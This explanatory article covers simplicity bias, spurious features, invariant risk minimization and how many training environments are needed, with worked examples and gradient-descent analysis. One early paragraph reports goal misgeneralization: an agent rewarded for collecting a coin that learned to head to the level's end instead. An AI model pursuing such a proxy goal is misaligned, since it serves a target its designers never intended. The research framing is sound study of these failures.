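# Simplicity bias and the number of spurious features that neural networks use

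## Why the number of spurious features determines how many training environments are needed

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn and rely on simple predictive features of their training data before complex ones. It appears under gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its error on the training examples. A feature is a function of the input that may help predict the label, which is the correct answer given with each example. Training data usually contain many features, some of which predict the label only because of how the data were collected. A network that uses these features will do well on similar data but worse on data from elsewhere.

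One way to avoid relying on spurious features is to collect data from several training environments and keep only the features that predict the label in the same way in all of them. In a simple mathematical model, a leading method for doing this needs more environments than there are spurious features. If simplicity bias makes a network use only a few simple features, far fewer environments might be enough.

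### Birds and backgrounds

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, an image set that many later papers use as a test. Its images are photographs of birds pasted onto photographs of landscapes, and the task is to label each bird as a waterbird (such as a gull or pelican) or a landbird. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the training data appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

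A classifier can get most of these pictures right from either the shape of the bird or the scenery behind it. The shape is a core feature (much of the literature calls it an invariant feature) because its relation to the label stays the same wherever the picture comes from. The scenery is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label can change elsewhere. A spurious feature that a trained network relies on is called a shortcut.

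Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average error over all the data pooled together and does nothing to discourage shortcuts. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, this way. It scored 97.3% on test images with the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training set, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The network had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 awkward ones, so the problem did not show up in its training accuracy.

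AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, faces the same difficulty because a proxy goal that matches the intended goal throughout training is a spurious feature of the reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to go to the end of the level instead. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) likens this kind of failure to shortcut learning.

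### Invariant risk minimization

Spurious correlations that arise from how data were collected tend to differ between collections, and a learning method can use those differences to identify spurious features. An environment is a source of training data, such as one photo archive, country or hospital, in which spurious features relate to the label in a particular way. Suppose that waterbirds appear on water 95% of the time in one archive and 80% of the time in another, while webbed feet predict the label equally well in both. The change in correlation shows that the background is spurious. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) made this point in *Invariant Risk Minimization* with the example of cows in green pastures, and added that the usual practice of shuffling all the data together destroys the information that separates stable features from unstable ones.

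Their proposal, invariant risk minimization or IRM, keeps the environments apart. It splits the model into a representation Φ, which computes some features from the input, and a classifier β, which turns those features into a prediction. Write R_e(Φ, β) for the average error, or risk, in environment e, and E for the number of training environments. The IRM objective is then:

minimize over Φ and β: (1/E) · Σ_e R_e(Φ, β)

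subject to: β minimizes R_e(Φ, ·) in every training environment e.

Without the second line, this is ERM with every environment weighted equally. The second line requires the same classifier to be optimal, given the representation, in each environment.

Two environments are enough to exclude one spurious feature, such as the background in the two archives. Suppose the background is coded as +1 for water and −1 for land, both kinds of bird are equally common, and landbirds appear on land as often as waterbirds appear on water. The best weight on the background, in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds for one label against the other), is then about 2.9 in the 95% archive and about 1.4 in the 80% archive. No single weight is best in both, so a representation that passes the background on to the classifier breaks the constraint. A representation that passes on only the shape of the bird satisfies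 it.

Real photographs have more than one spurious feature. In a given archive, blue tones, ripples, reeds and the height of the horizon may all correlate with waterbirds to different degrees. The spurious dimension, d_e, is the number of independent directions in which such features can vary. When d_e exceeds one, a representation can combine spurious features, and the combination may look stable across training environments even though none of the individual features is.

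### The linear theorem

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when this happens. Their model generates each example in three steps. The label y comes up +1 with some fixed probability and −1 otherwise. Given the label, the core features z_c and the spurious features z_e follow Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions:

z_c ~ N(y·μ_c, σ_c²·I), z_e ~ N(y·μ_e, σ_e²·I).

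The learner then receives x = f(z_c, z_e), where f may scramble the features but loses no information about them. The label probability, μ_c, σ_c and f are the same in every environment. The environments differ only in σ_e, the spread of the spurious features, and μ_e, a list of d_e numbers that gives the strength and direction of each spurious feature's association with the label. Each environment supplies infinitely many examples, so any failure comes from having too few environments rather than too little data.

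The theorem concerns the linear case, in which f and the representation Φ are both linear. It has two halves:

- If E > d_e, then every linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint with a non-zero classifier ignores the spurious features completely. This needs a mild condition on the environments, which fails only for coincidental values of their means and variances.
- If E ≤ d_e, and the means μ_e are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), then some representation satisfies the IRM constraint, uses spurious features, and has strictly lower error than the best predictor built on core features alone.

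Together, these results imply that the core-only predictor is the optimum of the IRM objective if and only if the number of environments exceeds the spurious dimension. Below that threshold, the objective ranks a predictor that relies on spurious features above the core-only predictor, so a better optimizer would not help.

The proof rests on one fact about Gaussians. If a feature has mean y·m and variance s², the best weight to put on it is 2m/s². Now blend the spurious features into a single number p·z_e, where p is a list of d_e mixing weights. Its mean is y times p·μ_e and its variance is |p|²σ_e², so the best weight on the blend is 2(p·μ_e)/(|p|²σ_e²). The IRM constraint holds if this value is the same in every environment, which means that for some number t

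p·μ_e = t·σ_e² in every environment e.

This gives one linear equation per environment in d_e + 1 unknowns, which are t and the d_e entries of p. Such a system always has a non-zero solution when it has fewer equations than unknowns, so a stable-looking blend exists whenever E ≤ d_e. Because the means are independent, there is a solution with t ≠ 0, and that blend predicts the label in training. Adding it to the core features lowers the error because it carries extra information.

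With d_e + 1 environments, there are as many equations as unknowns, and barring coincidence the only solution is p = 0. This rules out blends of spurious features that are separate from the core features, but a representation could also mix core and spurious features in the same output, Φ = A·z_c + B·z_e. For that case, Rosenfeld and colleagues rearranged the constraint to put all terms involving μ_e and σ_e on one side and a vector common to all environments on the other. When E > d_e, at least one environment's mean is a weighted sum of the others. Substituting that sum into the equation shows that the common vector must be zero, so B·μ_e = 0 in every environment. Since the means together span all d_e dimensions, B must be zero.

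Each new environment thus removes one dimension from the space of solutions. Arjovsky and colleagues had already described IRM in these terms and proved that roughly d − r + d/r environments suffice, where d is the dimension of the input and r is the rank of the representation (the number of independent features it passes on). For images, d can be very large. Rosenfeld and colleagues improved on this with a requirement that depends on d_e, the number of spurious features, instead of d. They also proved that fewer environments do not suffice, which the earlier work had left open.

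### Two spurious features, worked through

An example with d_e = 2 shows how the blend arises. Let z1 measure how blue the scene is and z2 how many reeds it contains, both relative to an average picture and with variance 1. In an archive of lake photographs, waterbirds appear in blue scenes and the number of reeds is uninformative, so the environment mean is (2, 0). In an archive of marsh photographs, waterbirds appear among reeds and blueness is uninformative, so the mean is (0, 2). The one core feature, the bird's shape, has mean 1 and variance 1 in every archive, and the two kinds of bird are equally common.

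| Environment | Mean of (z1, z2) | Best weight on z1 alone | Best weight on z2 alone | Best weight on z1 + z2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake (training) | (2, 0) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Marsh (training) | (0, 2) | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Zoo (added later) | (−1, −1) | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| New archive (test) | (−2, −2) | −4 | −4 | −4 |

Neither blueness nor reeds passes the IRM constraint alone, because the best weight on each is 4 in one archive and 0 in the other. Their sum does pass, because it has mean 2y and variance 2 in both the lake and marsh archives, so the best weight on it is 2 in both. With only these two environments, the sum appears to be as dependable a sign of a waterbird as the bird's shape.

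IRM selects a predictor that combines the shape and the blend, which classifies 95.8% of pictures correctly. The shape alone classifies 84.1% correctly, and the blend alone 92.1%. The blend's advantage over the shape is an instance of another result by Rosenfeld and colleagues. When the number of training environments E is at most the number of spurious features d_e, and the spurious signal is strong enough relative to the core signal, a predictor that ignores the core features satisfies IRM's constraint and outperforms the core-only predictor.

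In a new archive with mean (−2, −2), waterbirds appear in scenes that are less blue and less reedy than average. The blend now points to the wrong class, twice as strongly as it pointed to the right one in training. The classifier's accuracy falls from 95.8% to 4.2%, while a classifier that used only the shape would still score 84.1%.

A third training environment prevents this. Suppose we add photographs from a zoo that keeps its waterbirds on bare concrete and its landbirds in planted enclosures with blue walls, so that the mean is (−1, −1). The best weight on the blend is −2 there but 2 in the other two archives, so the blend breaks the constraint. No other nonzero mixture satisfies it either. The three equations are 2p₁ = t, 2p₂ = t and −p₁ − p₂ = t. The lake and marsh equations give p₁ = p₂ = t/2. The zoo equation then becomes −t = t, so t, p₁ and p₂ are all zero.

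(Equal variances are one of the coincidences that the theorem's side condition excludes, so strictly speaking the theorem does not cover this example. The conclusion survives anyway. When the variances are equal, subtracting the constraint in one environment from the constraint in another gives B·(μ_e − μ_e′) = 0. The lake and marsh means differ by (2, −2), the lake and zoo means by (3, 1), and only B = 0 is compatible with both.)

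If the third archive's mean had been (1, 1), halfway between lake and marsh, z1 + z2 would again have had mean 2y, and adding the archive would not have ruled out the blend. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for identifying the core features, which is that the differences between environment means span every spurious direction. E environments give at most E − 1 independent differences, so E must again be at least d_e + 1. Zhou, Li and colleagues note that fewer can suffice when the spurious features vary in only a few directions, and they conclude that the diversity of the environments matters more than their number. So d_e + 1 is the minimum for covering every spurious direction, and many more may be needed if the environments are chosen carelessly.

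### How far the count reaches

The theorem describes the exact optimum of the IRM objective in a linear setting. Simulations with linear data follow it broadly but not perfectly. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) reports that, with the number of environments fixed at three, adding spurious dimensions worsened every algorithm's results on some tests but did not harm IRM on others. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that IRM does even worse with non-linear representations.

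Two other algorithms can need fewer environments because they use information that the IRM constraint does not. Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, proved that when the labels fall into k classes, ⌈d_e/k⌉ + 1 environments can be enough, because each class supplies its own set of means. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, analysed a method that matches the distribution of features across environments. They showed that in a variant of the Gaussian model, the number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of d_e, while IRM has no guarantee of success until E exceeds d_e.

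The requirement is harder to meet in practice when d_e is larger. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have many more spurious than core dimensions, and fewer environments than either. They call the case E > d_e "perhaps unlikely". For example, someone collecting bird photographs might find five or ten archives that differ in useful ways, but if the scenery varies in 100 independent directions, the theorem requires 101 environments.

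### The reply from simplicity bias

The theorem's count includes every spurious direction in the data, whether or not any network would use it. It makes no reference to gradient descent, or to which of the many possible predictors training tends to produce. One reply to the theorem starts from that gap. It turns on reliance, meaning how much a network's output changes when someone scrambles a feature, as opposed to whether the feature can be read from the network's internal layers. The argument has three premises:

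1. A network trained by gradient descent relies on only a few of the features that predict the label in its training data.
2. Those few are the simplest predictive features.
3. Only the spurious features that a network relies on need excluding.

If all three hold, the number of environments needed should depend only on how many of the d_e spurious features are simple. For example, a network that would only ever use two of the hundred directions in the scenery would need three well-chosen archives instead of 101.

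## What makes one feature simpler than another

The second premise of the reply, that networks rely on the simplest predictive features, requires a ranking of features by simplicity. Paren (2026) reviews several proposed rankings in *Sometimes less is more* and finds no consensus. Paren expects the measures to agree closely on most real data, because each reflects how much information it takes to describe a feature. They can disagree about deliberately constructed features, and those cases show how much the ranking depends on the network.

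### Counting the pieces of a decision boundary

A decision boundary is the surface at which a classifier switches from one label to the other. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces its decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy the feature allows.

Each basic feature takes values along a number line. In a linear feature, one class falls between −1 and −0.1 and the other between 0.1 and 1, so a single cut at zero separates them. In a 5-slab feature, the values fall in five separate stretches that alternate between landbirds and waterbirds, so separating the classes takes four cuts, one in each gap. In general, a k-slab feature needs k − 1 cuts.

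This count is independent of how well the feature predicts the label. Shah and colleagues also use a noisy linear feature, in which a fraction p of the examples fall between −0.1 and 0.1 whatever their class. The best possible accuracy is then 1 − p/2, and one cut still achieves it. With p = 0.1, the noisy linear feature is right 95% of the time and a 5-slab feature 100% of the time, but the linear one still ranks as simpler. (Networks trained on such data can ignore the slabs altogether.)

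However, the pieces are hard to count for a photograph. For their image experiments, Shah and colleagues join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle and treat the digit as the counterpart of the linear feature. This is a sensible guess, but it does not follow from the definition.

### Reading a feature from an untrained network

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used a measure that works on images. They ran images through a network with fixed random weights, recorded the outputs of one of its upper layers, and trained a linear classifier to predict a feature, such as colour, from those outputs. The classifier's accuracy is the feature's decodability.

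One of their image sets shows ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours. In both ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older image network, colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. Hermann and Lampinen next trained networks on images in which two of these features each predicted the label perfectly. The order was the same after training, with colour far easier to decode than shape when those two were paired, and shape easier to decode than texture. The less decodable feature in a pair was sometimes harder to decode than it had been before training.

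These image results concern only what the network's layers contain. A second experiment tested which feature a network relies on. Each input was a string of 32 bits. Half the bits carried a feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the other half carried one that requires an XOR (which is true when exactly one of two bits is 1). The XOR feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, and Hermann and Lampinen varied the linear feature's agreement from 50% to 100%. They trained a five-layer multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which each unit feeds every unit in the next layer, and then tested it on data where only one of the features still predicted the label. The network relied more on the linear feature even when that feature agreed with the label only 80% of the time. The linear feature was also easier to decode before training.

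### Separating predictivity from availability

A network could prefer a feature because it predicts the label well or because the network can extract it easily. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call these properties predictivity, meaning how often the feature agrees with the label, and availability. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, they built data that let them vary each property independently.

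Hermann and colleagues gave each example a core value and a shortcut value, each drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1 and mean y·μ, where y is the label (+1 or −1). A feature's predictivity depends only on μ, with μ = 1.28 giving 90% and μ = 1.04 giving 85%. They multiplied each value by an amplification factor α and wrote it into a 100-dimensional input along its own random direction. Amplifying a feature makes it a larger part of the input without changing its predictivity.

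The two features are correlated within each class, so even the statistically optimal classifier relies partly on the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured a network's shortcut bias, which is its reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's reliance. Their reliance score runs from −1, for a classifier that uses only the core feature, to +1, for one that uses only the shortcut.

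In results averaged over ten runs, an eight-layer MLP trained on 3,200 examples favored the more amplified of two features when both had 90% predictivity. With enough amplification, it favored the shortcut even when the shortcut was less predictive. In one setting, the shortcut had 85% predictivity and 64 times the amplification of the core feature, and the shortcut bias was 0.53. The optimal classifier for those data gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut.

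On the same data, the bias was also larger in deeper networks, and larger in networks with nonlinear units than in networks with linear units. The linear networks came close to the optimal classifier. Hermann and colleagues also made features less available by passing them through layers of a random nonlinear network before adding them to the input. At equal amplification, the trained networks preferred the feature that had passed through fewer layers.

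A formula for this trade-off in two-layer networks assumes a very wide network and a small spread within each class, and it approximates the nonlinearity. According to the formula, a linear network is equally sensitive to both features whatever their amplification. A network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product α·μ. The ReLU network therefore becomes more sensitive to a shortcut with 85% predictivity than to a core feature with 90% once the shortcut's amplification is about 1.24 times as large.

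### Availability in pictures

In images, a feature that covers more pixels should be more available. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, to classify pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the shortcut and core values. When the two colours were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle grew as the circle grew relative to the square. With a circle four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards it even when the circle's colour was less predictive.

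They then trained ResNet-18 on 1,200 Waterbirds images in which the bird had a predictivity of 99%, and varied the predictivity of the background. They tested each network on 1,000 images in which bird and background supported the same label and 1,000 in which they supported opposite labels. If the background is less predictive than the bird and their errors are independent, the optimal classifier should follow the bird whenever the two conflict. But as the background's predictivity rose, the networks' accuracy rose steeply on the matching images and fell on the conflicting ones, while the optimal classifier's accuracy changed far less.

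The same pattern appeared in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with attribute labels. Hermann and colleagues used "Attractive", the label the networks had to predict, as the core feature and "Smiling" as the non-core feature. The comparison only requires a target and a competing cue, so it works even though "Attractive" is a questionable core feature outside the experiment.

These two experiments leave availability to explain what predictivity cannot. Hermann and colleagues also manipulated availability directly on Waterbirds, again with the bird's predictivity at 99%. They enlarged the bird, deleted one to eight of the cells around it in a 3×3 grid, turned the background grey, removed its fine detail or added noise to it, with at least 500 training runs for each type of change. Accuracy on conflicting images rose as the background became smaller, greyer, noisier or less detailed. The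 changes also affected a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with only its final layer retrained.

### Degree and the cost of learning

Theorists often study features of bits, where they can measure a feature's simplicity by its degree. Any function of inputs that are each +1 or −1 can be written as a weighted sum of products of those inputs, and its degree is the number of inputs in the longest product. The parity of d inputs is the single product x₁x₂…x_d. A staircase also includes the shorter products, giving the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂…x_d. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) use the sign of this sum as a feature and compare it with parity.

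For a given d, the parity and staircase features have the same degree, but the computation needed to learn them grows exponentially with d for parity and only polynomially for the staircase. The case d = 3 shows why. Someone who knows only x₁ can guess the staircase feature correctly 75% of the time, and a network can start from that partial success and add the remaining terms. Even knowing both x₁ and x₂ gives no information about the parity. Degree is therefore a good guide to how simple a feature is within one family of functions, but a poor guide across families.

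Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, measure how hard a feature is to learn. They shuffle every other feature, so that only that one can predict the label, and train a network on progressively larger portions of the data. Before each new portion, they compute how many bits it would take to encode its correct labels using the network's current predictions. They subtract the number of bits the final network would need, and the sum of these differences over all portions is the feature's description length.

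For example, each time a network guesses between two equally likely labels, it adds one bit to the description length. If it guesses for 20 examples and then predicts perfectly, the description length is 20 bits. If it guesses for 5,000 examples first, the description length is 5,000 bits. By this measure, a simple feature is one that the network learns from few examples. Marty and colleagues point out that description length depends on the learner as well as the feature, because a learning algorithm can have knowledge of the task built in. They use description length to predict which feature a network will rely on at a given amount of data.

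### One pair of features under each measure

Suppose every input is +1 or −1. Feature A is the value of one input, and feature B is the product of two others, which is an XOR. B is positive when its two inputs sum to −2 or 2 and negative when they sum to 0, so it is a 3-slab feature, which needs two cuts.

| Measure | Feature A | Feature B | After dividing A's input by 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pieces | 1 | 2 | No change |
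| Degree | 1 | 2 | No change |
| Decodability before training | Higher | Lower | Order could reverse |
| Availability | Higher | Lower | Order could reverse |
| Description length | Shorter (expected) | Longer (expected) | Order could reverse |

All five measures should rank A as simpler at first. Dividing A's input by 64 removes no information, since its sign still gives the value of A. But a network would need a weight 64 times as large to use it the same way, and gradient descent would adjust that weight more slowly. Hermann and colleagues showed that a difference in scale can outweigh a difference in predictivity, but they amplified features of the same kind, so their results do not show that a network would rely on B over A here.

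### Simplicity for a particular network

Linear pieces and degree are defined without reference to any network, so they can miss which features are easy for a network to learn. Measures that involve a network avoid this problem but risk circularity. If "simple" means "whatever networks end up using", the premise that networks use the simplest features is true by definition and predicts nothing. The premise is informative only if the ranking comes from something other than the trained network's behaviour, as it does when Hermann and Lampinen decode features before training or Marty and colleagues measure each feature in isolation.

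The ranking of features by simplicity depends on the architecture and on how the input is encoded. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, give the example of sorting digits into odd and even when a white patch sits in the bottom left corner of every even digit and the bottom right corner of every odd one. An MLP learns the patch because it is sensitive to position. A Deep Sets network cannot use the patch because it processes pieces of the image separately and combines them without regard to position. Paren compared MLPs with Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on parity features. The Transformers handled noisy features better than the MLPs did, but complex features worse. The two also differed in size, learning rate and regularisation, so the gap may not be due to architecture alone.

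How the data is encoded also affects which features are simple. Recording a length in centimetres instead of metres multiplies it by 100, which is more than the amplification that produced the bias of 0.53. Adding a column with the XOR of two bits turns an XOR feature into a linear one. A network would use two of the 100 spurious directions in the archive's scenery, and which two could therefore depend on the choice of network or how the images are prepared.

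A spurious feature doesn't have to be simpler than the core feature. Murali and colleagues tested this by stacking a spurious image on top of a core image, each of which predicted the label perfectly. They ranked the images by prediction depth, the number of layers a network needs before its answer settles. The core images showed coats and dresses and had an average depth of 3.9. When the spurious images were handwritten digits, with a depth of 2.2, a ResNet-18 scored 50.75%, about chance, once the spurious half was blank. When they were photographs of aeroplanes and cars, with a depth of 6.8, it scored 98.95%.

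The result was less clear when the core images were digits and the spurious cue came from an image set in which a small white patch marked one class, at a depth of 1.1. Accuracy on the core half alone averaged 68.78%, with a spread of about 20 points across four runs.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) defines shortcuts in this relative way. A feature is a shortcut only in comparison with another feature, and only for a given model. The spurious features that matter most for the reply to the environment theorem are those that are easier than the core feature for the network in question. In the stacked images, one such feature was enough to reduce accuracy to chance.

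## How gradient descent comes to favour the simplest feature

Gradient descent starts to favour one feature over another at the first update to the weights. Logistic regression on two features is enough to show how. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability for each label, so it is a network with no hidden layer.

### The first update

Let the label y be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. Let the spurious attribute a be +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background, and let a equal y with probability α. The input is x = (β_c·y, β_s·a), where β_c and β_s are the scales of the core and spurious features. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) uses this setup to study how a model learns the two features early in training.

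With weights w_c and w_s, the model's output is f = w_c·β_c·y + w_s·β_s·a. The product y·f is the margin, which is positive when the model is right and grows with its confidence. The loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−y·f)). Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the average, over all examples, of

(error factor) · y · (input), where the error factor is 1/(1 + e^(y·f)).

The error factor is close to 0 for an example that the model already gets right with confidence, and close to 1 for one that it gets badly wrong. If both weights start at zero, it is 1/2 for every example. With a step size of 1, the first update is then:

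- core weight: ½ · average of (y · β_c·y) = β_c/2
- spurious weight: ½ · average of (y · β_s·a) = β_s(2α − 1)/2

The factor 2α − 1 appears because y·a is +1 with probability α and −1 with probability 1 − α. The spurious weight therefore grows faster if and only if

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

The left side combines the feature's availability, which here is its scale, with its predictivity. If β_c = 1, β_s = 2 and α = 0.9, the spurious feature is wrong for one bird in ten. But β_s(2α − 1) = 1.6, which exceeds 1, so the first update sets the spurious weight to 0.8 and the core weight to only 0.5.

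The spurious feature's lead is larger in the output than in the weights because the model multiplies each weight by its feature's scale. The core feature contributes 0.5 to the margin and the spurious feature 1.6. For the 90% of examples where background and bird agree (the majority group), the margin is 2.1. For the other 10% (the minority group), it is 0.5 − 1.6 = −1.1, so the model now misclassifies all of them. In general, the model misclassifies the minority group after the first update when β_s²(2α − 1) > β_c². This can happen even when the core weight grows faster, for example with a spurious scale of 1.2.

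Fazla and Hashemi proved a version of this for very wide networks that process the core and spurious parts of the input with separate sets of weights. In their theorem, β_c and β_s measure how strongly the network responds to each part, so they correspond to the squared scales above. When the condition holds, the loss is initially below its starting value of log 2 on the majority group and above it on the minority group. The theorem does not cover later training. In a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, Fazla and Hashemi also found that the output due to the background alone levelled off much sooner than the output due to the bird alone.

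They also extended the calculation to several spurious attributes. Each attribute m starts growing at its own rate, β_m(2α_m − 1)/2, regardless of the others, so the first update can strengthen several features at once. If five weak attributes each have β_m(2α_m − 1) = 0.3 and the core feature has β_c = 1, no single attribute outweighs the core feature, but together they outweigh it by 1.5 to 1 on a picture where all five point the wrong way.

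### What long training does

The spurious feature's lead does not last in this model. If a straight line can separate the data, gradient descent on the logistic loss, run for long enough, tends towards the maximum-margin classifier, which makes the smallest margin on any example as large as possible for weights of a given total length. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) takes this result from earlier work.

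In the two-feature model, the margin is w_c·β_c + w_s·β_s on the majority group and w_c·β_c − w_s·β_s on the minority group. Any spurious weight, positive or negative, lowers one of the two margins, so it is best to put all the weight on the core feature. This is true for every α below 1, however large β_s is, because one group of counterexamples is enough to make using the spurious feature harmful.

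For β_c = 1, β_s = 2 and α = 0.9, gradient descent with a step size of 1 goes as follows.

| Updates | Core contribution to margin | Spurious contribution | Margin, majority | Margin, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.60 | 2.10 | −1.10 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 1.71 | 2.53 | −0.88 |
| 9 | 1.52 | 1.51 | 3.02 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 6.4 | 1.1 | 7.5 | 5.3 |

The model misclassifies the minority group for the first eight updates and classifies it correctly from the ninth. The spurious contribution then settles at ½·log(α/(1 − α)), about 1.1, while the core contribution keeps growing roughly as the logarithm of the number of updates. The spurious weight never reaches zero, but its share of the total very slowly approaches zero.

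When α = 1, by contrast, the training set has no counterexamples. Every input is y·(1, 2), so every update points in the same direction and the weights stay in the ratio 1 to 2 throughout training. The spurious feature contributes four times as much to the output as the core feature, so it determines the prediction if the background later stops matching the bird. But the core feature still contributes a fifth of the output on ordinary examples, and scrambling it would change the model's confidence. The model therefore does not show extreme simplicity bias, in which outputs do not respond to the other features at all. A linear model with two perfect features uses both, so exclusive reliance on one feature requires something that this model lacks.

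### Gradient starvation

Before the first update, the error factors are all 0.5. After it, the factor for the majority group falls to 0.11, because the spurious feature already helps the model classify those examples fairly confidently, while the factor for the minority group rises to 0.75. The second update adds only 0.17 to the core weight, compared with 0.5 for the first. The majority examples, which make up nine in ten, now contribute much less, and much of the second update comes from the few examples that the spurious feature gets wrong.

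Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. The most frequent features in a dataset hold back the learning of rarer ones that are just as informative. They analysed the effect in networks with one hidden layer, under strong assumptions about the data and the initial weights. In the simplest case, each class consists of one repeated input, and the time a class needs to reach a given accuracy is inversely proportional to its frequency and to the size of its input.

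*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) defines starvation in terms of how strongly the network responds to each feature at the end of training. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the final response to feature 2.

The two-feature model with α = 1 satisfies this definition when the loss includes weight decay, a small penalty on the size of the weights (here with a coefficient of 0.01). Adding a spurious feature of scale 2 reduces the core feature's final contribution to the margin from 3.36 to 0.93. The core feature is just as informative as before, but a smaller contribution from it is enough to lower the loss.

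Their theorem covers a wider class of models. It assumes two classes, logistic loss with a little weight decay, two features that overlap slightly across the examples, and a network so wide that its output stays nearly linear in its weights throughout training. Under those assumptions, the stronger feature always starves the weaker one. The proof also uses approximations that hold when the overlap and the weight decay are both small.

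A small change in the training data can make a network rely on a single feature. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 500 hidden units on two curved clusters of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the clusters, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a vertical line could just separate the clusters, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout (switching off random units during training) and a different optimizer did not bring the curved boundary back.

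Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalizes large outputs instead of large weights. In their equations, this removes the term through which one feature's progress affects another's. In the two-feature model with α = 0.9, the penalty removes the spurious feature because it gives every example the same ideal margin, and both groups can reach that margin only if the spurious weight is zero. With α = 1, the penalty doesn't do this, because no example distinguishes the features.

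Gradient starvation alone weakens the slower feature but does not eliminate it. A network ignores a feature only if gradient descent also barely picks it up at the start.

### One linear feature against one slab

Shah and colleagues proved that this happens in a network with one hidden layer. The first of their d input coordinates is a linear feature, equal to −1 for one class and 1 for the other. The second is a 3-slab feature, which is 0 for one class and either −1 or 1 for the other. Either feature alone is enough to classify every example. The remaining d − 2 coordinates are Gaussian noise.

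The network adds up k hidden ReLU units, and the theorem assumes the following:

- Training changes only the first layer of weights. The output weights stay fixed at random values of ±1/√k.
- The initial first-layer weights are small, and d is large relative to √k·log k.
- The number of training examples is at least of order d², and each batch contains a constant fraction of them.
- The loss is the hinge loss, which falls in a straight line as the margin rises and is zero once the margin reaches 1.
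- Training lasts a constant number of steps.

With high probability, the trained network then makes almost no errors on new data, and the weight from the linear coordinate to each hidden unit is about 2/√k. The weight from the slab coordinate stays close to its tiny initial value. Ignoring logarithms, the linear weight is at least √d times the slab weight, or about 100 times for inputs with 10,000 coordinates.

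The first update already favours the linear coordinate. At the start, the many noise coordinates determine which examples activate a given unit, so each unit is active on about half the examples, nearly independently of the label. Its weight on a coordinate changes in proportion to the average of y times that coordinate. This average is 1 for the linear coordinate, but 0 for the slab coordinate if the values −1 and 1 are equally common, because they cancel and the other class contributes nothing. The network can use the slab only after it builds units that respond to one side of it, and early gradients do little to build them.

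Meanwhile, the network learns to classify the examples using the linear coordinate. With weights of 2/√k on that coordinate, about half of the units are active on any example, and together they give an output of about 1 with the correct sign. At that point the hinge loss reaches zero and the gradients stop. This is the strongest form of gradient starvation, because the slab gets no useful gradient at the beginning of training and none at the end.

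Shah and colleagues add that the result holds even when the linear feature separates the classes by a much smaller gap than the slab does. Their experiments extend the finding to deeper networks. But the theorem assumes a short training run and a loss whose gradient can become zero, so it leaves open what happens under the logistic loss, whose gradient never quite reaches zero.

### Why the maximum-margin network uses one coordinate

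Morwani and colleagues answered that question for a broader family of data, again with one hidden layer. They assume that the input coordinates are independent given the label. One coordinate separates the classes with a single cut at zero, and its values are always at least γ away from zero. No other coordinate can separate the classes with a single cut, because its values include 0 in the negative class and both −1 and 1 in the positive class. At least one of these other coordinates still separates the classes perfectly with a more complicated rule.

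The theorem further assumes γ ≥ 1, a logistic loss, an infinitely wide network and initial weights on a scale at which the hidden units change substantially during training (the "rich" regime). It also assumes that training converges and meets some technical conditions. The network that training converges to then depends only on the linear coordinate. Replacing all the other coordinates with those of a different example does not change the output, no matter how many of them also separate the classes.

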